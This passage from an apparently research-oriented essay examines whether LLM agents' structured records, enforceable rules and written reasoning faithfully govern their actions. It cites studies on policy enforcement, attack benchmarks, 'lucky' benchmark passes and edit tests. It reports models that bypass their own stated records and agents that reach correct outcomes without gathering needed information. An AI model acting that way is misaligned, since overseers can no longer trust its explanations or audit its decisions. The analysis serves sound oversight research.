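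There is a trade-off between coverage, which is the share of an agent's decisions that go through the record, and content, which is how far the record narrows down what the agent will do. It is easy to get full coverage with almost no content, or a lot of content about a few steps.

A better plan for the calendar bug might run the tests, ask a model for the likely cause, ask which file to change, ask for a patch, apply it and run the tests again. This sets the order of the steps and stores each answer. If the program passes only the stated cause to the call that picks the file, the details of this bug can affect that choice only through the stated cause. This is useful, but the model then can't use anything in the test output that the stated cause leaves out. The reasoning behind all three answers also still happens inside the model calls. The plan can't drop those calls for a bug like this,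 and CaMeL's failed tasks show that a program can fail when it can't adapt to what the agent finds.

Typed actions cover every tool call, because the harness refuses any call without a type. How much a reader learns from the type depends on the tool. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) points out that a single call can run an arbitrary script, including one the agent wrote earlier that contains a `git commit`. If an agent put its edits, tests and commit into one script and ran it as `change-state`, the label would be correct, but a reader would learn very little from it.

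The tool's name doesn't determine the action's type either. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentLens* that reading a test file is exploration before the agent has changed anything and may be verification afterwards. Their fixed rules label each action using the history of the run, and the labels matched the consensus of five engineers and two models on 93.8 percent of 192 actions. An agent therefore may not need to declare such broad types. But the rules label every `pytest` command as verification, so they can't distinguish an experiment on a suspected cause from a final check. The Epistemic Agent's types were meant to capture that distinction.

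Logs record the exact content of every call but omit decisions that produce no call. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was adding a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects. Partway through, the agent wrote that it would build a separate conversion path and leave the existing one alone. It assumed that the new path would still use developers' own conversion functions. A list of its calls would show the edits that followed, but not the assumption behind them.

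The assumption was false. An AI reviewer that had read the message registered a conversion function that always returns 999, and the new path returned 1.

Luo and colleagues tested more widely whether such records help, using 339 agent-written code changes with 882 known problems, which a model had listed by comparing the changes with reference solutions. Reviewers with only the code found 23.03 percent of the problems on average, and reviewers who also had the full record of the run found 25.87 percent. Reviewers given a simpler view based on the agent's messages found 29.03 percent. The messages apparently contain much of what a reviewer needs, and long command output may make reviewing harder.

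### Rules that software can enforce

Most attempts to formalize part of an agent's work specify which actions the agent may take, and ordinary code checks each action before it runs. They don't formalize the agent's reasons for those actions.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. This one makes the agent ask the user before it sends money outside the family:

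```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

A simulated household robot given hand-written rules carried out none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories. Without the rules, it completed up to 79 percent in the worst category. The rules lowered its success on safe tasks only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. These are good results, but the team wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the test set's risks, and a deployed robot will meet hazards that nobody listed.

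Rules written by OpenAI's o1, now an old model, were less reliable. They caught 87.26 percent of risky code and prevented violations in 5 of 8 driving scenarios. For the robot, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56 percent and a recall of 70.96 percent, which would mean that few of the actions the rules blocked were safe, but that the rules missed about three in ten unsafe actions. They also say the rules stopped 95.56 percent of risky cases, which contradicts the recall figure. One rule meant to prevent dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

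Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, go further and prove that the rule's code is correct. A model turns a request such as "no emails to outside addresses" into a Python function *p* and a set of formal constraints. After a round of clarification and testing, a program verifier tries to prove

{*C*pre} *p* {*C*post},

which means that whenever the conditions *C*pre hold before *p* runs, the conditions *C*post hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and revises the code.

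On a benchmark of attacks on agents, VeriGuard reduced the attackers' success rate to zero with all four models tested. A plain language-model judge did too, but agents' task completion rate was 12 to 23 percentage points higher under VeriGuard. It's less clear that the proofs contributed, because when Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time, the attackers' success rate reached zero before they added formal verification.

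The proof also covers only the function. A model wrote the constraints, and Miculicich and colleagues say a person has to confirm that they match the request. While the agent runs, another model call reads its output and fills in the function's arguments. In an example from VeriGuard's prompt, the text is a request to email alex@example.com and a Dona Jhonson. It gives no address for Dona, but the expected output lists dona@example.com. A proven function would then approve or reject an address that the model made up.

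Several papers from 2026 identify the same weak point, the translation of English policies into formal ones. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* warns that enforcement can't recover a condition omitted from the translated policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a correct translation must agree with the English text on every decision in every state the system can reach. That would be hard to establish, because English rules often don't settle cases their writers didn't foresee. *interwhen* uses Lean to prove that its checkers match a formal specification, but a person must still compare the specification with the original policy. It also mentions rules such as "prioritize customer satisfaction", which are hard to specify formally.

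When only some rules can be written as checkable steps, it makes sense to mark which ones were. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant with a rule that turning on the air conditioning should close any window open more than 20 percent. A model compiles this rule into a query for the window positions, a comparison with 20 and a call to close each window above that threshold. If the software can't validate the call's arguments, the rule remains only as advice to the model.

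### How many rules qualify

A fairly large share of a narrow task can be written as checkable steps. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, judged that ordinary software could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for customer-service agents, 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant and 34 of 57 for an assistant that handles medical records. That is 74 percent overall, and nearly all the checks were simple, such as looking up whether a flight has already departed before canceling the ticket.

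The remaining requirements concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation, or common sense. Software can enforce some of them if the designer changes what they mean. For example, an airline agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation", but the tool would then stay blocked for a customer who writes "I'd like my money back for the delay".

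General-purpose agents are a much harder case. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks. Of the 55 for general-purpose agents, none included checkable rules that applied across tasks.

Coding agents often do have written rules, in instruction files that developers keep with their projects. Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 rules from 64 popular projects. About 17 percent concerned only reasoning, communication or style, and 38 percent required inspecting the contents of files. The other 45 percent concerned events that the operating system can observe, such as running a command or opening a file. "Run the tests before committing" becomes, for one project:

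```
kill exec "git" "commit" unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0
```

Writing that line requires knowing which command runs the tests. Among the rules that left some trace in files or system events, only 26.4 percent contained all the information needed to enforce them. The rest depended on the project or the current task. Zheng and colleagues therefore have the agent write the formal rules itself, but it cannot change rules loaded before it starts. In a test with 190 recorded situations, the system detected 77.2 percent of violations, compared with 34 to 40 percent for three alternatives. It mishandled 18 of the 76 situations in which the agent had done nothing wrong.

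These shares probably overstate how much of an agent's work software can check, because people write down the rules they can put into words, and most of the judgments in a bug fix have no rule. Zheng and colleagues looked for suitable tasks in OctoBench, a coding benchmark that scores agents against checklists, and found that only 21 of 217 had a relevant checklist item that their system could enforce.

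### Formalizing part of the reasoning

*Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions* (Ranaldi, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) introduces QuaSAR, a method that partly formalizes the reasoning itself. The researchers think the bottleneck in systems like Faithful Chain-of-Thought is having to translate the whole problem. QuaSAR has the model pick out the relevant variables and predicates, restate the problem in a mixture of symbols and English, reason step by step in that mixture, and give the answer. For the parking lot, the model might define *c* = 3 and *a* = 2, explain that the total is *c* + *a*, and conclude that there are 5 cars.

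GPT-4o answered 87.4 percent of a set of algebra questions correctly with QuaSAR, compared with 84.3 percent with an ordinary chain of thought and 73.6 percent with Faithful Chain-of-Thought. On graduate-level science questions, which would be hard to translate fully, QuaSAR scored 55.4 percent and the ordinary chain of thought scored 50.2 percent. Smaller models gained little or did worse unless the team trained them on examples.

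The notation covers more, but it no longer guarantees that the answer came from the argument, because no solver runs the symbols and the model writes the "5" itself. It may still make the argument easier to check.

### Why mathematics is different

The classification of finite simple groups sorts the basic building blocks of finite symmetry into a few infinite families and 26 exceptions. Its proof fills about 15,000 pages, by Scientific American's count. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version of the proof in 24 days. Results like this in mathematics might suggest that better models will soon formalize everything else too.

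The agents had a fixed target because *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) had already stated the theorem in Lean, with an axiom in place of the missing proofs. A contributor to a Zulip thread (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024) expected the 26 exceptions to be easy to define and the proof to be so long that it should become a standard challenge for AI. People can closely examine a short statement and its definitions, and the proof checker can verify the proof. A wrong definition would still give a valid proof of some other theorem, but there are relatively few definitions to check.

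The task "Fix the meetings that show at the wrong hour" has no formal statement of what a correct fix is. If someone had a complete formal specification of the calendar app, an agent could prove that its patch met the specification, and the user might not care how the agent found the patch. But writing that specification would usually take far longer than fixing the bug.

Even a checked proof doesn't record why the agents tried one lemma before another. Mathematicians can still accept the proof because its validity doesn't depend on how the agents found it.

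### Good outcomes from poor processes

Without a specification, developers usually check the outcome, for example by running a project's tests on the agent's patch. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, works this way. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that SWE-bench doesn't check whether the agent debugged the problem in the way the developer asked. *CXBench* (2026) gives customer-service agents separate verdicts for this reason. An agent that files the right banking dispute passes the outcome check even if it skipped a disclosure it had to make first.

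Sahoo and colleagues measured how often coding agents succeed through a poor process, which they call a Lucky Pass. For each of 47 SWE-bench tasks, they merged several successful runs into a graph of known ways to solve it. They then scored other runs from 0 to 100, mainly on how much they overlapped with the graph and how orderly they were. An agent lost points for repeating failed attempts or undoing its own progress. Of 1,136 successful runs, 122 scored below 47 and counted as lucky, which is 10.7 percent. They fell into five groups:

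| Type of Lucky Pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 |
| Partial fix that the tests failed to catch | 41 |
| Short fix with no verification | 19 |
| Valid but unusual solution | 15 |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

The headline figure mixes different problems. The 15 valid solutions are arguably not deficient. The outcome check failed to catch the 41 partial fixes, but better tests could. (Weak outcome checks are common, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found such problems in seven of ten agent benchmarks.) In the remaining 66 runs, or about 6 percent, an apparently sound fix came from a poor process.

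The rate also depended heavily on the model, ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2 percent for GPT-4.1, and all eight models are now old. The cutoff of 47 was the score that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot study, and a different cutoff would change the rate. Still, passing the tests doesn't show that an agent worked sensibly.

FACADE, a benchmark by Forshaw, tests more narrowly whether an agent gathered the information needed to justify its action. For example, an agent might correctly approve a refund without looking up the purchase date. Forshaw tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 17 task designs and found agents that consistently reached the right outcome on incomplete information. Such agents pass ordinary benchmarks but may fail when conditions change or someone tries to exploit them.

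Changing only one tool's name and description turned an agent from fully exploitable to fully compliant. The effect appeared with all three companies' models, though to different degrees. This suggests that the wording of a typed action's schema can change what an agent does as well as how it describes its actions.

FACADE can score the process because its designer decided in advance what information each action requires. Nobody has such a list for the calendar bug, where the agent discovers which information matters as it works. An agent can also gather information without using it. Soni (2026) notes in *ToolFailBench* that an agent that never calls a necessary tool and one that calls it but ignores the result can have similar final accuracy.

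### Formalizing only the steps that matter

A supporter of structured records could accept all this and reply that most steps don't need a guarantee, since it rarely matters, for example, which file an agent opened first. An agent takes few steps with serious consequences, such as sending a payment, deleting a database or pushing code to customers, and it often takes them through known tools.

Hong and colleagues' experiments support this for narrow tasks. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable ones in 20 to 78 percent of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Enforcing those rules in software eliminated the violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Blocked agents often had a chance to try something else, which may be why the checks didn't reduce the number of tasks completed.

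The benefit depends on how well the rules fit the task. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had models translate a policy for a medical-records agent into enforceable rules, then added constraints from existing software. They replayed recorded runs of ordinary tasks against the combined rules. The rules blocked 94 to 100 percent of the runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. Mondl and colleagues present this as strong coverage, but a rule against all writing would block 100 percent, and they didn't measure how many legitimate tasks the agent could still complete.

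Consequential steps are also harder to isolate when an agent can run any command. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, checks on tool calls caught almost nothing when the forbidden action happened inside another program. Checks in the operating system caught far more. Agents without these operating system checks behaved unsafely in 106 of 361 tasks that invited harmful behavior, such as leaking passwords. The checks stopped 78 of those cases, using rules a model had written from the task description alone. They also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks where the unprotected agent had behaved safely. Some of the 28 cases they missed involved harmful messages or file contents, which no rule about commands would catch.

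The reply is largely right about permissions, at least where the dangerous actions go through a few known tools. It is much weaker for explanations, because the decision that matters may come long before the step that software can check. In the cattrs case, the harmful decision was an assumption in a message, and the later edits would have satisfied any rule about which files the agent could change. A harness can require human approval before a coding agent deletes a failing test, but the reviewer still has to decide whether to believe the agent's reason.

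## Whether editing a structured record changes the decision

A reviewer who doubts an agent's stated reason could change it and see whether the agent acts differently. With a free-text reason, the result would be hard to score because several actions might fit the new reason equally well. Somov and colleagues avoided this by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule determines the decision from the record. This is the most direct test so far of whether a structured record causes a model's decision.

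### Edits with a known answer

Like the chemistry exam described earlier, each task has an input X, a record M and a decision Y. It also has a deterministic function C that computes the decision M implies. In the exam prompts, every checklist item is worth one point, so C counts the items marked true. After someone edits the checklist, C gives the grade that a faithful model should give.

If the model's record was correct, the experimenters introduced an error that changed the decision the record implied (a counterfactual edit). If the record was wrong, they replaced it with the right one (a correction). They then showed the model the original input again, followed by the edited record as though the model had just written it. The model only had to add the decision.

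In one case, a student had explained why each electron removed from a silicon atom takes more energy than the last. Qwen-3 8B correctly marked seven of the eight checklist items true and gave a grade of 7. The experimenters then changed one of those seven items to false, so that C gave 6, and the model changed its grade to 6.

For another student, the same model marked four checklist items true but gave a grade of 6. Somov and colleagues write that this checklist supports a 6, but under the task's rule it gives a 4. When the model received the correct checklist, which had two true items, it changed the grade to 2.

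The main scores measure how often the decision agrees with the record. For case *i*, let *m*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ be the record and decision before the edit, and *m*ᵢ′ and *y*ᵢ′ those after it. With 1[…] equal to 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not,

F_ID = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[C(*m*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ]

F_Strong = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[C(*m*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ and C(*m*ᵢ′) = *y*ᵢ′]

Δ = F_ID − F_Strong.

F_ID is the share of cases in which the model's decision matched its own record, and F_Strong is the share in which it matched both before and after the record was edited. The gap Δ is the share of cases that looked faithful before the edit but not after it.

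The first student's case counts toward both scores, but the second counts toward neither because the original grade didn't match the checklist, even though the correction worked. Suppose the model gives a 7 in a third case, someone edits the checklist to imply a 6, and the model still gives a 7. Over these three cases, F_ID would be 2/3, F_Strong 1/3 and the gap 1/3.

### How 12 models responded

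Somov and colleagues tested 12 models on four benchmarks. These are averages over all 12, so the gaps are subject to rounding:

| Benchmark | Record | Decision | Agrees before edit (F_ID) | Agrees after edit | Agrees both times (F_Strong) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grading checklist | Score | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 |
| AVeriTeC | Yes-or-no answers about a claim | Supported or refuted | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 |
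| TabFact | Formal query on a table | True or false | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 |
| CRUXEval | Values of a program's variables, line by line | Program's output | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 |

The paper reports an average gap of about 18 to 23 points on three of the benchmarks, apparently excluding the largest model.

The small gap on TabFact is misleading. The models' verdicts rarely matched their own queries even before the edit, so there was little agreement to lose. Of the verdicts that did match, about 25 percent no longer matched after the edit, compared with 28 percent on RiceChem and about half on CRUXEval.

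The largest gap came from the largest model. On CRUXEval, Qwen3-235B agreed with its own record in 74 percent of cases, but only 16 percent agreed both before and after the edit. One of the paper's examples suggests why:

```
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2
```

For the call `f(3)`, the correct record lists `y` as 4, and the output is 8. The experimenters change `y` to 7 in the record, which implies an output of 14. But the program is still in the model's input, and a model that is good at reading code can work out 8 from it without the record. Qwen3-235B got 71 percent of the outputs right before any edits, so it could probably do this more often than the smaller models could.

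The program actually returns 8, so the model gave the right output by ignoring the edit. But it may not have used the record at all, so a reader can't rely on the record to learn how the model reached its answer.

Stronger models relied less on the record only on some benchmarks. On RiceChem, the three largest had gaps of only 6 to 13 points. Models that graded without a checklist matched the official score 27 percent of the time, so they had no good alternative to the checklist. On AVeriTeC, models without a checklist reached the right verdict 82 percent of the time, and the gap was much larger. As in the necessity argument for free-form reasoning, a model is more likely to use a record that it needs. Four benchmarks are too few to establish the pattern, but it suggests that a record could become less faithful as models improve, even if its format stays the same.

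### Why corrections work less well

Most models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. This is unfortunate because teachers usually edit a checklist to correct it.

Somov and colleagues report the difference but do not fully explain it. Part of it may arise because a model receives a correction only if it got the record wrong, so corrections fall on harder cases. Corrections can also change more at once. In the examples above, the counterfactual edit lowered the grade by one point, while the correction lowered it by four. A model that still misreads the student's answer may be less likely to follow the corrected checklist.

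Changing some of the wrong records into different wrong records would help separate these possibilities. If those edits also failed to change the models' decisions, the difficulty of the cases would be the more likely explanation.

### Letting a tool decide

The experimenters then moved C out of the model. After filling in the checklist, the model had to pass its true and false values to a tool named `calculate_score`, and the tool's output became the grade. Across eight models, most of the remaining gaps were below 3 points. The main exceptions were small models that had trouble writing a correct tool call, such as Gemma-2 2B, which still had a gap of 26 points on RiceChem.

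This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the models had started to reason from the record. In the tool version, Y = C(*a*), where *a* is the argument the model writes, so the model needs only to copy the record into *a* to score perfectly. The architecture determines everything after that, as it did for the parking-lot program. The remaining gap comes from copying errors, which a developer could also remove by having the software pass the record straight to the tool.

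*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes the same contrast in agents. It found that agents given their plan as text departed from its structure more often as plans got longer. Agents whose software chose each next step from the plan had to follow it.

The tool also made the answers less accurate on three of the four benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 49 to 28 percent on TabFact, from 40 to 30 percent on CRUXEval and from 59 to 50 percent on AVeriTeC, and it rose by a point on RiceChem. Presumably the models had been reaching some right answers despite a bad record, and the tool prevented this. On TabFact, 28 percent is worse than guessing between true and false, so many of the queries probably didn't run. Guaranteeing that the answer follows from the record makes the record's quality matter more, because no later step can make up for a mistake in it.

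### Difficulty or bypass

The original gap reported in the paper has two possible explanations. The model may try to follow the record but miscalculate C, or it may bypass the record and decide from the input. Somov and colleagues conclude that the gap is mostly due to miscalculation, although they attribute the CRUXEval results to the model actively bypassing the record.

The tool experiment can't show which explanation is right. Both predict that the gap will shrink, because the model doesn't have to do the computation and also can't answer directly.

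A model can rely entirely on the record and still show a sizable gap between F_ID and F_Strong. Suppose a model always works from the checklist but counts correctly only 80 percent of the time, with independent errors before and after the edit. Its F_ID would be 0.8 and its F_Strong would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, a gap of 16 points.

It is more informative to compare agreement before and after the edit, because C should be about equally hard both times. On RiceChem, average agreement fell only from 63 to 58 percent, so miscounting could account for most of the 18-point gap there. On CRUXEval, Qwen3-235B's agreement fell from 74 to 17 percent, which is very hard to explain by the difficulty of C. The same model agreed with 83 percent of the edited checklists on RiceChem, so it could handle edited records in general. I therefore think "largely computational" describes the chemistry grading fairly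 well but the code tracing badly.

AVeriTeC is less clear because its instructions call for a verdict based on the checklist but don't specify how to combine the answers. The worked examples in the prompt may have made the rule clear, but some models may still have followed the checklist and combined its answers differently.

Results with stronger instructions provide some evidence of bypass on AVeriTeC. The standard prompt didn't mention that the record might be edited, so a model that noticed a contradiction could reasonably have trusted the evidence instead. The strongest prompt instructed models to treat the record as the ultimate truth, even when it contradicted common sense. With that prompt, F_Strong rose from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1 70B. The instruction didn't make the rule easier to compute, so these models could probably have followed the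 record under the standard prompt too.

Other models didn't respond this way. Qwen-3 8B fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on AVeriTeC and stayed at 0.30 on CRUXEval. Qwen3-235B fell from 0.10 to 0.01 on AVeriTeC, but its accuracy also dropped to zero. That is far below chance for a choice between two verdicts, so the software probably couldn't parse its answers.

Experimenters could separate two kinds of failure that F_Strong combines. If an edit should lower the grade from 7 to 6, a model that still gives 7 has probably bypassed the checklist, while one that gives 5 has probably miscounted. Experimenters could also show the model the checklist without the student's answer, to measure how well it counts when it can't grade the answer directly.

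### Training models to follow edits

Somov and colleagues also trained two models to follow edited records, using direct preference optimization. Each training example pairs a preferred answer, which follows the edited record, with a "stubborn" answer, which keeps the original decision. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the stubborn one, while limiting how far the model can move from its starting point.

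For Qwen-3 8B, the results were:

| Benchmark | F_ID before → after training | F_Strong before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.73 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.72 → 0.93 | 0.31 → 0.29 |
| TabFact | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.26 |
| CRUXEval | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.37 |

Most of the 21-point gain on RiceChem seems to come from better counting rather than from following edits more often. F_ID rose by slightly more, and of the cases that agreed before the edit, 83 percent still agreed after it in the untrained model and 85 percent in the trained one. That share rose from 68 to 79 percent on TabFact and from 55 to 62 percent on CRUXEval, which is better evidence that the training taught the model to follow edits.

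On AVeriTeC, accuracy rose from 63 to 92 percent after training while F_Strong barely changed, so the gap between the two grew from 41 to 64 points. An auditor who looked only at accuracy and agreement between records and verdicts would have thought the trained model was much more faithful.

The other model, Llama-3.1 8B, gained 3 points or less on three benchmarks. It gained 12 points on CRUXEval, but the results there varied by about 14 points between training runs.

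### What the test leaves out

All 12 models are open models from 2024 and 2025, partly because the experimenters had to write the beginning of the model's reply, which most closed models don't allow. The experimenters also switched off the reasoning mode of the Qwen 3 models. A model that could reason between the record and the decision would probably count better, but it could also go back to the input, so reasoning could widen or narrow the gap.

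Editing the text may be an imperfect way to measure how a model uses text it wrote. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared text edits with changes to a model's internal activations. Their models looked up a chain of made-up facts and stated each intermediate result in a fixed format. The researchers replaced the activations at one stated result with those from a run in which that result was different, then checked whether the final answer changed to match. Qwen3-4B's answer did so 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 88.2 percent when they edited the text.

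Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that scores from text edits should be treated as upper bounds on reliance. That may be too strong. Changing the activations for the original fact in the prompt also worked only 83 percent of the time, so part of the difference may come from limits of the method. But if text edits do overstate reliance, the models in Somov and colleagues' test may have used their records even less than their scores indicate.

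The more serious limits for agents are that every test case was a single decision and had a known correct record. There is no function C to determine what an agent should do if its reason for deleting a test changes from "obsolete" to "still needed".

### What an agent version would need

An agent version of the test could start with situations where a rule determines the next action. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) does this for customer-service agents. It changes either one field that matters to a shop's or airline's policy, so that a different tool call becomes correct, or an irrelevant field, so that the correct call stays the same. For example, if a policy allows refunds within 30 days, the edit might change the purchase date from 20 days ago to 40. But these edits change the situation, X, whereas a test of faithfulness would have to leave the order unchanged and edit what the agent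 had written about it.

The experimenters would also have to return the agent to the exact moment of the decision. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes software that does this by repeating every recorded action from the start and checking that each result is identical. The software then replaces one action and lets the agent continue. As a control, it also replays the original action and lets the agent continue, because an agent may behave differently on a second run even if nothing has changed. A test of reasons could use the same procedure but replace the reason instead of the action.

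The edit would have to change every place where the agent had recorded the fact. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent whose edited reasoning listed a file as unlocked still treated it as locked, apparently because a later line in the same reasoning contained an instruction not to touch it. Long agent histories contain many such repetitions. The test would also have to follow the agent for several steps, since a changed reason might affect a later action but not the next one.

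I found no study that meets all these conditions. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) is the closest in design. The model chooses one of six actions, such as "option A", "veto" or "defer", after the experimenter edits a field that should determine the choice. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-max chose correctly every time, even when they saw only that field. However, the field contained the code for the action, so the models mainly had to copy it, as in the tool experiment. When Jia substituted a field from an unrelated event, GPT-5.4-mini followed it in 96 percent of cases. These models had little other information to use, so the result doesn't conflict with the bypass on CRUXEval. The study also tested only single decisions, using fields the agent hadn't written itself.

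*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) presents an audit of agents' reasoning, but its experiments edit the reasoning behind answers to ordinary questions and don't test tool calls.

In studies of agents at work, the correct effect of editing a record is less precisely known. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that tampering with the full records of earlier runs that agents consult made them do much worse, but tampering with short summaries of lessons usually made little difference. In one system that stored only summaries, removing them lowered success on web tasks, while replacing their text with meaningless characters had almost no effect, so the presence of a summary apparently helped more than its content. Many summaries were vague, though, so agents may have had little to follow, and a success rate can't show whether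 a particular action changed.

Plans can also affect agents without being followed. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) collected 21,120 runs of a coding agent under eight conditions, which included removing, adding and reordering steps of its plan. Removing a step made agents less successful even when they usually skipped that step. A change in performance after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the agent was following the record. The developer supplies these plans, so the study doesn't test the agents' own reasons.

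Robots allow a more exact measurement because researchers can compare their movements directly. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026), a planner gives a robot's controller the points it should move to. Erasing those points changed the movements 0.6 percent as much as ordinary random variation did, and the robot completed just as many tasks. The controller was evidently working from the camera and the instruction.

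A redesign raised that figure to 42.6 percent while keeping the controller responsive to the camera. Another design made the controller depend so heavily on the plan that it used the camera too little to correct its course, and task success fell to 15 percent. An agent that has to adjust to what it finds can therefore rely on its record too much as well as too little. Relying too much isn't a problem in chemistry grading, because the checklist contains everything needed for the score.

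## Whether agents act on the reasoning they write

In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), Pedram Mouseli and Massieh Moayedi test agents' free-form reasoning with a small file-management task in which ordinary code can work out which actions are allowed. The agents' actions there depended heavily on the reasoning they had just written. Other experiments show that reasoning can omit part of what influenced an agent, and that an agent's final message can conflict with its tool calls.

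### The file-lock task

The agent manages three log files and a file called `report.txt`. It must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave `report.txt` locked at the end. It issues one command per turn, for up to eight turns.

The first message lists which files are locked. Three times during the task, a background job flips the lock on a random file and reports the file's name but not its new state. If `gamma.log` starts unlocked and the job flips its lock once, the agent has to work out that the file is now locked. The prompt always contains the full history of events and commands.

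Mouseli and Moayedi ran two small models as agents with reasoning on and off, and measured what share of their attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one. With reasoning, the share fell from 22.8 percent to between 1.4 and 2.3 percent for Qwen3-8B, and from 15.2 percent to between 3.4 and 4.8 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. The agents didn't achieve this by doing less. Qwen3-8B completed about three-quarters of its tasks with reasoning, compared with 44 percent without.

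The ranges cover three setups that kept different amounts of the agent's earlier reasoning in the prompt. The amount kept made little difference. Reasoning afresh at each step lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points, and also keeping all the earlier reasoning lowered it by only another 0.5. In episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate by a further 2.8 points.

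### Swapping the reasoning

To test whether the agents acted on their written reasoning, the researchers built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file started out locked. The model reasoned about each history separately. The researchers then gave it the locked-file history with the reasoning it had written for the unlocked-file history.

With its own reasoning, neither model ever moved the locked file. With the swapped reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. This was almost the full possible effect, because even when the file really was unlocked and the reasoning matched, the models moved it on that turn in only 45 and 41 pairs, respectively. When the reasoning stayed the same, changing the history changed whether the agent moved the file in at most two pairs.

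In a harder version, the background job flipped the file's lock once before the decision. Qwen3-8B again followed the swapped reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own reasoning. The swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely moved the file when using its own reasoning, whether the file was locked or not.

These agents relied on their reasoning much more than most models relied on structured records in Somov and colleagues' code-tracing test, probably because the agents did badly without reasoning. The benefit of reasoning may shrink as models improve. Among Qwen3 models, reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.5 points at 8 billion parameters and by 11.5 points at 14 billion.

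Smaller edits had almost no effect. When the researchers changed only the statements about the file's lock, such as "locked" to "unlocked", the agent's decision whether to move the file changed in just one pair. The agents apparently followed the plan, which the edits had left unchanged, so this result doesn't show that they ignored their reasoning.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports a similar swap with a robot that writes out its reasoning before it moves. When the instruction named the wrong thing, supplying the reasoning for the right one recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. Supplying the wrong reasoning with a correct instruction lowered success by 20.8 points. People can therefore correct or misdirect such a robot by editing its reasoning.

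### An accurate table was not enough

A designer might hope to replace long free-form reasoning with a short structured record of the relevant facts. Mouseli and Moayedi tested something close to this. They took 400 saved decisions per model and varied the text that came just before the command:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: attempts on locked files | Qwen3.5-9B: attempts on locked files |
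|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
| Accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

The table lowered the violation rate per attempt, but the agents made many more attempts, so the number of violations did not fall. Qwen3-8B checked a file's lock 155 times without the table and 18 times with it. With the table, it could answer questions about the locks almost perfectly but still tried to move locked files. It evidently needed the reasoning to get from knowing that a file was locked to deciding to leave it alone.

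The agents' own notes show a similar pattern. Without new reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B broke the rule in 39 of 400 decisions when its prompt contained no notes from earlier turns. It broke the rule in 24 when the prompt included only the sentences from its notes that stated a lock value, and in 8 when it included only those that combined a lock value with an action. The difference was smaller and less certain for Qwen3-8B. Notes about what to do may help an agent more than notes about facts.

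Here the table replaced the agent's reasoning, so the result doesn't count against giving an agent both a table and time to reason. A harness that looked up each file in the table before running the command would have blocked every forbidden move. In this task, the accurate structured record was therefore more useful to ordinary code than to a model that had to act immediately.

### Notes that go out of date

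A correct note can also become wrong. After finding 75 decisions per model where the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, the researchers announced that the background job had locked it.

When the models could not reason again, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of the 75 cases with its notes and in 10 without them. Qwen3.5-9B moved it in 17 cases with its notes and 20 without them, so its notes did no harm. When the models had their notes and could reason again, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 21 cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 1.

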